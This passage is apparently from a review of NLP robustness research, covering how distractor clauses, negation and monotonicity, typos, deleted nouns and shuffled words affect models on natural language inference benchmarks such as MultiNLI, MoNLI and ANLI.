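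For seven of the eight models in that study, the most harmful position was the start of a sentence. One written answer suggests why. The premise repeated "red is red" several times before "Look, there's a legend here", and the hypothesis mentioned a well-known hero. The model described the premise as a series of repetitions and ignored the clause about the legend, the only part that mattered. It found no connection with the hypothesis and answered "neutral".

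The negated clauses did much less harm when models judged whether a text was positive or negative. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, and none of the eight models lost more than about 8 points. This is consistent with models treating an added clause as a claim that needs support, because a text can be positive overall whatever its last few words are. But this task also has only two possible answers, which leaves less room for accuracy to fall.

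Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested newer models on the 2018 stress tests but combined the results into one score, so the effect of added clauses can't be separated out. With eight worked examples from SNLI, GPT-4o got 78.3% of the stress-test pairs right, compared with 91.0% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Part of that gap may be due to the source sentences rather than the changes made to them, since most of the stress-test sentences come from MultiNLI, which is more varied than SNLI's photo captions. The stress-test score rose to 82.4% when the examples included a reason for each of the three labels and the model had to produce such reasons before choosing a label.

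### The objection that nobody writes like this

The strangeness of ending a sentence with "and true is true" may itself make the sentence harder to interpret. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people expect what a speaker says to be informative and relevant. When a remark seems to be neither, they look for a hidden point. People usually take "war is war," for example, to mean that terrible things happen in wars. A reader might similarly take "and true is true" as a sign that the writer expects to be doubted.

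Naik and colleagues raised this concern and had three annotators label altered pairs. Their labels matched the gold labels for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs. On unaltered MultiNLI pairs, an individual worker matches the gold label about 89% of the time, so the clauses made little or no difference to people. There is no such figure for the negation set, on which the models did worst. In a separate check of 100 altered pairs, the annotators found two ungrammatical ones, both for reasons unrelated to the clauses.

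These results answer one form of the objection, that the sentences were too confusing to have a clear label. If they were, people would have done badly too, but people lost nothing measurable on the word overlap set, while the models lost an average of 17 points.

A low score on these tests shows that a model's answers depend on irrelevant words, at least when those words are unfamiliar. MultiNLI's training data presumably contains very few tautologies of this kind, so the encoders had little chance to learn to ignore them. The score therefore does not show how many mistakes a model would make with the irrelevant remarks that occur in real reports or conversations.

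### Irrelevant text that people might write

Natural distractors are easier to use in tasks where a question has a fixed answer than in NLI. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, compared them with tautologies. They took 520 short logic problems, each with a passage of rules and facts and a yes-or-no question, and added irrelevant sentences before the passage. Some were tautologies from a list of 22, such as "True is not false". Others were facts from Wikipedia, which follow Grice's principles, or simple general statements such as "All dresses are clothes".

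Seven language models solved the problems in two ways. When they answered in plain language, average accuracy stayed at 73 to 74%, whichever kind of clause was added. When they translated the passage into formal logic for a theorem-proving program, average accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points. Tautologies and general statements lowered accuracy the most, and the Wikipedia facts had little effect.

The models seem to have tried to translate only the sentences that looked like logic. Many formal languages have no symbol for "true" by itself, so a translation of "True is not false" often contained an undefined term that the program rejected. Adding a tautology before the passage lowered the share of GPT-4o-mini's translations that the program could read from 98% to 87%. When a translation failed, the method guessed at random. For the two best models, one tautology lowered accuracy and more tautologies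 did not lower it further, whereas each additional general statement did.

The stable results in plain language come with two qualifications. The prompt warned the models that parts of the passage might be irrelevant, and two of the three worked examples contained distracting text. Hoppe and colleagues also added sentences only to the passage, which corresponds to the premise, and XLNet and GPT-4 had lost little performance when text was added to the premise.

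Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems have less uniform effects. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences that fit the topic to 100 grade-school problems. The stability score is an accuracy that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. The table compares this score with each model's accuracy on the original problems, both in percent.

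| Model | Original problems | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 68.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 72.9 |

Only GPT-4o-mini was clearly affected, and even the mildest additions lowered its accuracy by more than a fifth. Phi-4-mini was the weakest model on the original problems but lost no accuracy, so models that solve more problems aren't always better at ignoring distractions. To check that the additions hadn't changed a problem, Golsefid had a language model judge whether the new text still entailed the old one. This check is itself an NLI task, and an easy version of the test problems in which a clause is added to the premise.

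The topic of a distractor may matter less than one would expect. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines what happens inside language models when an irrelevant sentence precedes a factual question. The sentence drew the attention of certain model components and lowered the correct answer's score, whether it concerned physics, the geography of another country, or a different fact about the same country. By default, the experiments used the most damaging sentence for each question. Using a random sentence, or the same one for every question, changed the size of the effect but not the pattern.

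## Negation that changes the answer

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* that a model only has to ignore the "not" in "and false is not true". To understand a negation that changes the answer, a model has to work out which part of the sentence it negates and how that affects what can be inferred from the sentence.

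### Scope and monotonicity

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The man does not own a dog", the "not" applies to owning a dog. In "The man who does not drive owns a dog", it applies only to driving, so the man still owns a dog.

Within the scope of a "not", inferences between general and specific terms are reversed. If *D* is the set of dogs and *A* the set of animals, then *D* ⊆ *A*, so

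*x* ∈ *D* ⇒ *x* ∈ *A*, but *x* ∉ *A* ⇒ *x* ∉ *D*.

Being a dog entails being an animal, and not being an animal entails not being a dog. The same holds in whole sentences.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The man owns a dog | The man owns an animal | Entailment |
| The man owns an animal | The man owns a dog | Neutral |
| The man does not own an animal | The man does not own a dog | Entailment |
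| The man does not own a dog | The man does not own an animal | Neutral |

The last pair is neutral because the man may own a cat. Linguists call a position in a sentence upward monotone if replacing the term there with a more general one keeps a true sentence true, and downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) lists several sources of downward monotone positions besides negation, including quantifiers, the "if" part of conditionals, and superlatives. For example, "If an animal gets in, the alarm will sound" entails "If a dog gets in, the alarm will sound".

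### Swapping nouns under "not"

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI) to test this reversal. They took sentences from SNLI's training data, chose a noun in each and looked up broader and narrower terms in WordNet. They kept a term only if it occurred in SNLI's training data and fitted the sentence. For instance, they changed "The three children are not holding plants" to "The three children are not holding flowers".

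Each replacement produces two pairs, one for each order of the sentences. One is always entailment and the other neutral, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Naik and colleagues also reversed pairs to get neutral ones in their number test, but the position of an added phrase revealed the label. In MoNLI both sentences have the same form, and a model has to know which noun is broader. Of MoNLI's 2,678 pairs, 1,202 have the noun in the scope of "not", and the other 1,476 have no such negation.

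The rule determines the labels, but people still had to judge the sentences. Geiger and colleagues assembled the pairs by hand, removed unnatural ones and corrected mistakes in the SNLI sentences.

They tested four models trained on SNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows accuracy after further training on some of the negated pairs.

| Model | SNLI test | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after further training |
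|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 95.5 |
| Recurrent baseline | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

BERT did best on the pairs without "not", scoring 94.4%, and worst on the pairs with it. The high score shows that it could identify which nouns were broader. If it had ignored the "not" in the negated pairs, it would have got about 94% of them wrong and scored about 6%, which is close to its actual score.

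SNLI contains only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, so the models had little opportunity to learn the reversal. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suggest that even these pairs may not involve this kind of inference.

The researchers further trained the models on 1,002 of the negated pairs and tested them on 200 others with different nouns. All four models then did well, which the researchers took as weak evidence that the models had learned to reverse the relation in general. The 95.5% score of the model that adds up word vectors supports their caution, because that model ignores word order and cannot tell which words a "not" applies to. It could still score well because the "not" in these pairs always applies to the noun that changes, which means that MoNLI tests monotonicity but not scope.

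Since all the new training pairs contained a "not", a model could even have learned to reverse every inference of this kind, including those without the word. BERT probably didn't learn this, because it still scored 90.5% on SNLI. ESIM's SNLI score fell to 56.9%.

Geiger and colleagues also looked for the reversal inside BERT. They compared BERT with a simple algorithm that determines which of two nouns is broader and reverses the result if there is a "not". If BERT works this way, some internal vector should represent the relation between the nouns, and replacing it with the vector from another sentence pair should change BERT's answer as the algorithm predicts. They made about seven million such replacements at one place in the network and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 sentence pairs within which every replacement had the predicted effect. Groups of that size would be extremely unlikely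 by chance, but the largest covers less than 4% of MoNLI.

### Negations that leave the label unchanged

Hossain and colleagues studied how often negation matters in ordinary benchmarks. Between 23 and 30% of sentences in their samples of reviews, conversations and books contained a negation. The share was 1.2% in SNLI, 7.2% in RTE (a collection of pairs from the early textual entailment contests) and 22.6% in MultiNLI.

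They then examined 100 pairs with a negation from each benchmark, and called a negation unimportant if removing it would leave the label unchanged. In RTE, 76% of the negations were unimportant, compared with 48% in SNLI and 52% in MultiNLI. For example, one premise describes a man "with no shirt on" who performs with a baton, and the hypothesis is that he is doing something with a baton, which follows whatever he is wearing. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, by Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, reports the same pattern across eight collections of text.

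A benchmark can therefore contain many negations without revealing a model's weakness in handling them. For example, RoBERTa scored 88.0% on the MultiNLI development pairs with a negation and 87.9% on the whole development set.

For a harder test, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each benchmark and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, which produced 4,500 new pairs. The table shows one original pair followed by the three new pairs made from it.

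| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are near the computers | Entailment |
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are not near computers | Contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are near the computers | Neutral |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are not near computers | Neutral |

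### Why people had to label the new pairs

People wrote the negated versions, and a program then combined the sentences into new pairs. Two annotators labeled each new pair, and a third person settled disagreements. No rule could have derived all the new labels from the original ones, because an original label covers only the case where the premise is true. In another set, the original premise and hypothesis both state that a lot had been vacant. The original label is entailment, as in the pair about computers, but negating both sentences gives entailment for the vacant lot and neutral for the computers.

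A simple relabeling rule can give the wrong label even when only the hypothesis is negated. The rule would swap entailment and contradiction and leave neutral unchanged. About a third of the original SNLI and MultiNLI pairs were presumably contradictions, so about a third of the new pairs should be entailments, but the annotators found only 21% for SNLI and 24% for MultiNLI. One likely reason is that a "not" on the main verb doesn't always deny the whole sentence. If a caption describes a man playing the guitar, "A woman is asleep" can be a contradiction because both sentences in an SNLI pair are assumed to describe the same scene. But "A woman is not asleep" doesn't follow from the caption, which mentions no woman.

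Human labels can be wrong too. In one published example, "Tropical Storm Debby is not blamed for several deaths across the Caribbean" is labeled as entailing "A tropical storm has not caused loss of life". This is wrong because another storm may have killed people, just as a man without a dog may have some other animal.

The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent. For the last column, Hossain and colleagues added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest.

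| Source | Most frequent label in new pairs | Original pairs | New pairs | New pairs, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 78.9 | 75.8 | 62.5 | 88.2 |
| SNLI | 56.5 | 91.6 | 51.9 | 75.3 |
| MultiNLI | 39.3 | 87.9 | 66.7 | 67.3 |

Without further training, RoBERTa did worse on the RTE and SNLI pairs than a model that always gives the most frequent label. RTE has only two labels, and 78.9% of its new pairs are "no entailment", so much of the gain from further training could come from learning to give that answer. The MultiNLI pairs are the most balanced, with 25% entailments, 36% contradictions and 39% neutral pairs. On the MultiNLI pairs kept for testing, further training raised RoBERTa's score only from 64.0% to 67.3%.

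These pairs also test negation less purely than they appear to. Hossain and colleagues examined a sample and found that 42 to 56% of the negations, depending on the source, were still unimportant.

### Negating part of a sentence

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of negation scope called NaN-NLI. Its premises come from a reference grammar of English, and in most of them "not" applies to only part of the sentence. For example, "They saw not one but three dolphins" rules out one as the number but still entails that they saw dolphins. "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" likewise entails that she felt betrayed.

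The researchers wrote roughly five hypotheses for each premise, changing as few words as possible. Moving a "not" can change its scope. The premise "She didn't promise to help him" and the hypothesis "She promised not to help him" form a neutral pair, because she may have promised nothing. Two of the researchers labeled all 258 pairs, of which 117 are contradictions, 97 entailments and 44 neutral.

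RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.580 on this set, compared with 0.676 on Hossain and colleagues' MultiNLI pairs and 0.862 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with a negation. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct with the share of pairs with that label that it finds. On this set, the model labeled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 premises. Most of its errors were false entailments, as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap.

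Further training on Hossain and colleagues' pairs raised the score to 0.629. The improved model made no errors on phrases like "not on Friday but on Saturday", but got 56% of the pairs wrong when "not" was combined with a quantifier, as in "not all". Given the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", it accepted the hypothesis that more than three of them did.

Some of these labels are debatable. Truong and colleagues label "One of them did not make the mistake" as a contradiction of the same premise, but there may have been a fourth person who got it right.

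### Language models in 2023

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested prompted language models on all three collections. They began with GPT-Neo and related models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, and most scores were no better than guessing.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest of these, GPT-J, and for two models with 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The hint was a sentence telling the model that the question required reasoning about negation.

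| Test | Most frequent label | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated RTE pairs | 78.9 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Negated SNLI pairs | 56.5 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Negated MultiNLI pairs | 39.3 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| NaN-NLI | 45.3 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| MoNLI with "not" | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

GPT-J scored 21.1% on the RTE pairs, exactly the share that are entailments, so it may have answered "entailment" every time. GPT-3 is far larger, but its scores were still close to or below those from always giving the most frequent label. InstructGPT did much better on four of the five tests, which suggests that training mattered more than size. Truong and colleagues caution that InstructGPT's training may have included similar tasks.

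InstructGPT didn't improve on MoNLI, and the hint lowered its score. The researchers suspect that it used the fact that dogs are animals to wrongly infer "does not own an animal" from "does not own a dog". BERT had made the same error three years earlier. The MoNLI test had only 200 pairs, so a score of 47% is compatible with guessing. In a small trial, the newer ChatGPT did well on difficult examples from these benchmarks, and the researchers warned that their findings might not apply to later models.

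*A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues, 2023) tested negation outside standard NLI. It used templates to make 360 sentence pairs and asked models whether one sentence negated the other. GPT-4 answered 78.3% correctly, while GPT-3.5 answered 43.1% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Conditionals made the task harder than it sounds. For example, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam" is not the negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam", since both can be true.

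In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied negative prefixes. They gave models facts about invented athletes and sports and asked whether a sentence was plausible. LLaMA-65B answered 89.0% of these questions correctly. When the question used "implausible" but the worked examples still used "plausible", its accuracy fell to 22.8%. It rose to 90.7% when the examples used "implausible" too. The model could therefore handle the prefix, but it seems to have copied the pattern of the examples instead of following the question's wording. GPT-4 did not show this drop, scoring 56.7% with "plausible" and 66.6% with "implausible".

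### Models of 2025 and 2026

Training on ordinary NLI data still doesn't teach models the reversal that MoNLI tests. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, and each got 6.0% of the negated MoNLI pairs right. Two small language models, the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, scored 43.5% and 48.5% when given no examples, which is no better than guessing.

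The researchers then trained the models further to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. RoBERTa's best score rose to 21.5%, more than three times its original score but still far below chance. The best Llama score was 51.0%. The same training helped the larger Llama more on *ScoNe* (2023), which tests reasoning about negation, including its scope. Its accuracy there rose from 53.4% to 64.4%. BERT and RoBERTa scored above 99% on several parts of the two tests when trained on the tests' own examples.

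Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested a simpler skill, which is comparing two statements about the same event. Let *p* be +1 for an affirmative premise and −1 for a negated one, let *q* be the same for the hypothesis, and let *m* be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 if they do not. The answer then depends on

*r* = *m* × *p* × *q*,

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means that the premise doesn't settle the matter. If both sentences state that John did not visit a place, *r* = 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the hypothesis is true.

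A program can label such pairs without human help because they consist of a name, a verb and a place or object, with no broader or narrower terms. When one relevant statement appeared alongside two irrelevant ones, Qwen3-8B got 98.9% of the answers right and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Of seven models of similar size, these two and one other passed all the preliminary tests. The other four scored below 60% when the premise and hypothesis described different events.

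Both models did worse on natural sentences. Following Hossain and colleagues, Doan and colleagues assembled 155 sets of four MultiNLI pairs, choosing only sets whose labels fit the formula.

| Model | Made-up sentences | MultiNLI pairs | Complete sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 80.2 | 54.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 89.4 | 54.8 | 18.1 |

A model that ignored every "not" and always answered "true" would get half of these pairs right but no complete set. Phi-4 Mini did only slightly better than that on single pairs, so the complete sets it got right are clearer evidence that it used negation at all.

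The researchers also changed the models' internal states, much as Geiger and colleagues had done with BERT. They looked for one part of the state that represents whether the events match and another for whether the sentences agree in polarity. Replacing both parts made Qwen3-8B give the predicted answer in over 92% of cases, compared with less than 3% for either part alone. But the formula covers only simple cases. For example, "No one visited the museum" makes "John visited the museum" false, but the formula treats these as different events and leaves the answer open.

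All the models in these two studies are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) includes commercial models, but it tests question answering. When "not", "never" or a similar expression was added to a question, the models changed their answers only 28.9 to 62.6% of the time. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that six models were much less accurate on negated prompts than on affirmative ones, although by one measure negation affected their output more than 95% of the time. A negation may therefore make the original answer less likely without making another answer the most likely.

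The form of the negation also still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not".

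## Misspelling, removing and shuffling words

The last of the six stress tests misspells one word in each sentence pair. Other researchers have changed the sentences more drastically, by deleting every noun or putting the words in random order. A typo rarely changes the correct label, so a lower score suggests a weakness in the model. But a pair without nouns often lacks the information needed to choose a label, so accuracy should fall close to chance. If it stays high, the benchmark probably contains annotation artefacts.

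### One misspelled word

Naik and colleagues chose a random word in each hypothesis and either swapped two neighbouring letters ("the" becomes "teh") or replaced one letter with one beside it on an English keyboard ("methods" might become "methids"). Their printed example has the misspelling in the premise, which doesn't match this description. Aspillaga and colleagues, who used the released files, show a misspelling in the hypothesis ("athleet"), which does.

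Such an edit can also turn a word into another real word, such as "trial" into "trail" or "cat" into "car", and the label may then be wrong. Naik and colleagues do not report having annotators check these pairs, but most of these edits do not produce an English word.

The table gives accuracy on the matched sets in percent.

| Encoder | Original | Misspelled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 51.1 | −23.1 |
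| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 68.3 | −5.4 |
| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3 | 66.6 | −4.7 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 58.3 | −12.0 |
| Recurrent baseline | 70.2 | 65.0 | −5.2 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 60.3 | −3.2 |

As on the distraction tests, Nie and Bansal's encoder lost the most. It scored lower than the model that ignores word order.

Most of these encoders look up each word in a fixed list of word vectors. A misspelled word is not on the list and gets the vector for unknown words, so the model loses the word's meaning. Chen and colleagues' encoder also uses the word's letters, most of which are still right. Naik and colleagues give this as the reason its accuracy drops only slightly.

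They attribute the other small losses to averaging. If one of *n* word vectors changes by *d*, the average changes by only *d*/*n*, or a tenth of *d* in a ten-word hypothesis. An encoding that keeps the largest value in each dimension can change more, because a single word can supply the largest value in many dimensions. The scores of two similar models support this explanation. InferSent, which keeps the largest values, lost 12 points, while the recurrent baseline, which averages, lost 5.

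Naik and colleagues also compared the two kinds of typo with each other, and compared typos in content words (nouns and adjectives) with typos in function words (conjunctions, pronouns and articles).

| Encoder | Swapped letters | Neighbouring key | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 43.0 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
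| Balazs and colleagues | 66.6 | 67.0 | 66.6 | 68.4 |
| InferSent | 57.8 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 |

Misspelling a noun and misspelling "the" produced scores less than two points apart, although one would expect the noun to matter more. Naik and colleagues suggest that this is because many content words are names for which the models had no vector even when spelled correctly. They also saw no considerable difference between the kinds of typo. This holds for three encoders, but Nie and Bansal's scored almost five points lower when letters were swapped than when a letter was replaced by one from a neighbouring key, and the margin of error is only about one point.

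The main results apparently come from the content-word version of the test, because the scores are identical. With letters swapped in any word, Nie and Bansal's encoder would have lost 31 points instead of 23.

### Newer models and more typos

Pretrained language models start from higher scores than the recurrent baseline but lose about as much, 5 to 7 points. In the tests by Aspillaga and colleagues, RoBERTa fell from 90.0 to 85.3%, XLNet from 89.2 to 83.5% and BERT from 86.0 to 79.5%. *Adversarial NLI* reports that adding its examples to RoBERTa's ordinary NLI training data improved the model's scores on antonyms and numbers but made almost no difference on typos, where it scored 86.3% with them and 86.2% without.

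Adding one typo per hypothesis is a mild test. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that adds as many typos as the user wants and imitates real typing. It alters long words more often, never changes numbers or a word's first letter, and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the errors were generated without regard to the keyboard.

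Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models and concluded that NLI is relatively robust to typos, while mathematical reasoning is not. Their detailed figures for the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 leave room for doubt. As typos increased from 10 to 70 per hundred words, its accuracy fell from 55.8 to 43.2% in NLI and from 53.8 to 38.8% in mathematics. Guessing scores 33% in NLI and close to nothing in mathematics, so Gemma lost more than half of its advantage over guessing in NLI, but only about 28% in mathematics.

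Accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to these losses. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B did. Typos can still lower accuracy when a model reasons step by step. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90% of 100 mathematics problems this way, but only 70% when the text contained swapped letters.

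### Deleting all the nouns

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, used damaged sentences to test the benchmark instead of the model. They labeled every word in MultiNLI with its part of speech and removed one class of words at a time. BERT, fine-tuned on intact sentences, scored 83.7% on the matched development set. It still scored 69.8% without nouns, 72.4% without adverbs and 74.0% without verbs. Removing conjunctions lowered its score by only one point.

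The result for adverbs is surprising, since MultiNLI has about 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs. This may be partly because standard taggers count "not" and "never" as adverbs, and these words are among the strongest annotation artefacts in the corpus.

BERT correctly labeled some pairs whose label a reader could not work out. One neutral pair has the premise "The had been found in a in the" and the hypothesis "The that was in the was powdered". But sometimes the remaining words are enough to infer the label. "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" look like a contradiction even without their nouns, because "not all" conflicts with "every". A high score on damaged pairs is therefore not due to artefacts alone.

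BERT might also have filled the gaps, since its pretraining included guessing missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, tested this with RoBERTa on a set of paraphrases. RoBERTa guessed a missing noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. Gap-filling could therefore help a little, but would leave most nouns unrecovered.

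What a small drop in accuracy means depends on the task. In one of the eight tasks in the 2022 study, RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were favourable with 94.6% accuracy, and with 87.3% accuracy without the nouns. A review without nouns may still contain the word "awful", which is a good reason to call it unfavourable. In NLI, the label depends on how two sentences relate, so it is harder to justify an answer from a few remaining words.

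### Shuffling the words

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) kept all the words but changed their order. For each sentence pair, it made 100 shuffled versions in which no word stayed in its place. When "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", RoBERTa still predicted "entailment".

They found that RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the pairs in MultiNLI. This shows very little, because a model that picked labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. A more useful measure is the average percentage of shuffled versions that a model labels correctly, among pairs it labeled correctly in their original order. This was 70.7% for RoBERTa and 84.2% for InferSent. A model that adds up word vectors would score 100%, because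 it cannot detect a change of order.

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, chosen only from those that RoBERTa had labeled correctly. RoBERTa's perfect score on these pairs was therefore guaranteed. One expert got 58% right and the other 38%, which shows how little a person can recover from such sentences.

### A benchmark written to fool models

If artefacts explain the high scores on damaged pairs, a benchmark with fewer artefacts should produce lower scores. *Adversarial NLI*, or ANLI, is the usual candidate for such a benchmark. Workers received a short passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that a model would label incorrectly. They saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in each of the two later rounds. Other workers then checked the pairs that had fooled the model.

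According to one passage, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat contradicts this, but the model answered "entailment".

The test sets contain only checked pairs that the model labelled wrongly. A pair with an obvious clue to its label would rarely get in, because the model would have used the clue to label it correctly. The model was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the other two, each trained on the examples collected so far. *Adversarial NLI* reports that RoBERTa trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored 62% on MultiNLI but 29 to 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, which is no better than guessing. After training on ANLI's hypotheses as well, it scored 43 to 50% on those rounds, so ANLI has some artefacts of its own.

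Talman and colleagues (2021) found that removing the nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the first round of ANLI from 73.8% to 43.7%, more than twice the drop they had found for BERT on MultiNLI. Shuffling all the words lowered it to 35.5%. They concluded that ANLI is a better test of inference than MultiNLI.

However, accuracy may fall further on ANLI simply because deleting nouns removes more information there. ANLI's premises are passages of several sentences, and by Talman and colleagues' counts, a pair from the first round loses about 28 nouns, compared with about 8 for a MultiNLI pair.

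### Eight language models without the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated these experiments with large language models. Another reason for doing so was that language models train on web text, which may include the benchmarks, so a model might label a damaged pair correctly because it has memorised the original.

The researchers tested eight models. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, whose training text is also public. The researchers could access the other four only through a hosting service: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Only Grok reasoned before answering. The eight do not include the strongest systems of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

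The tests corrupted the text in 19 ways. Some removed one class of words, some kept only certain classes, such as nouns and verbs, and some shuffled single words or runs of two or three words. Another removed the whole premise. The hosted models were tested on only some of these.

Because the models start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance performance that each one keeps,

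*R* = 100 × (*s*ₚₑᵣₜ − *c*) / (*s*꜀ₗₑₐₙ − *c*),

where *s*꜀ₗₑₐₙ is accuracy on the original pairs, *s*ₚₑᵣₜ is accuracy on the damaged ones, and *c* is the score from guessing. RoBERTa got 87.8% of the original MultiNLI pairs right and 72.8% of those without nouns. Guessing scores 33.3%, so

*R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72.

A model that loses nothing scores 100, and one that falls to chance scores 0.

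Accuracy alone can make the loss look worse than it is, because damaged text pushes some models towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI pairs, up from 52% on the original ones. Its scores for the three answers might still have differed from pair to pair in a useful way. To find out, the researchers took each answer's average score over all pairs, *s̄*ₗ, and subtracted it before choosing the answer:

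*ŷ*ᵢ = argmaxₗ (*s*ᵢₗ − *s̄*ₗ).

Here *s*ᵢₗ is the model's score for answer *l* on pair *i*. If "neutral" scores highly on every pair, the correction removes this constant advantage without using correct labels. It raised DeepSeek's retention without nouns from 22% to 49%. The corrected figure measures what the model's scores can still distinguish, but someone using DeepSeek would see the uncorrected answers.

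The table shows the results in percent, with the three rounds of ANLI averaged. The figures for RoBERTa, Mistral and Grok are uncorrected.

| System | MultiNLI, original | MultiNLI, kept without nouns | ANLI, original | ANLI, kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
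| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept more on MultiNLI (36 to 72%) than on ANLI (14 to 29%). Mistral's 36% may be too low, because its provider doesn't return the answer scores needed for the correction, which made a large difference for DeepSeek. The larger OLMo scored 10 points higher than the smaller one on the original ANLI pairs, but without nouns the two kept similar shares on both benchmarks.

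Grok is the exception. It did better on the original ANLI pairs than on MultiNLI, and with nouns removed it kept almost as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%). But the researchers gave it only 400 items per task, and its figures are also uncorrected. A result from one model cannot show whether reasoning in general makes the difference.

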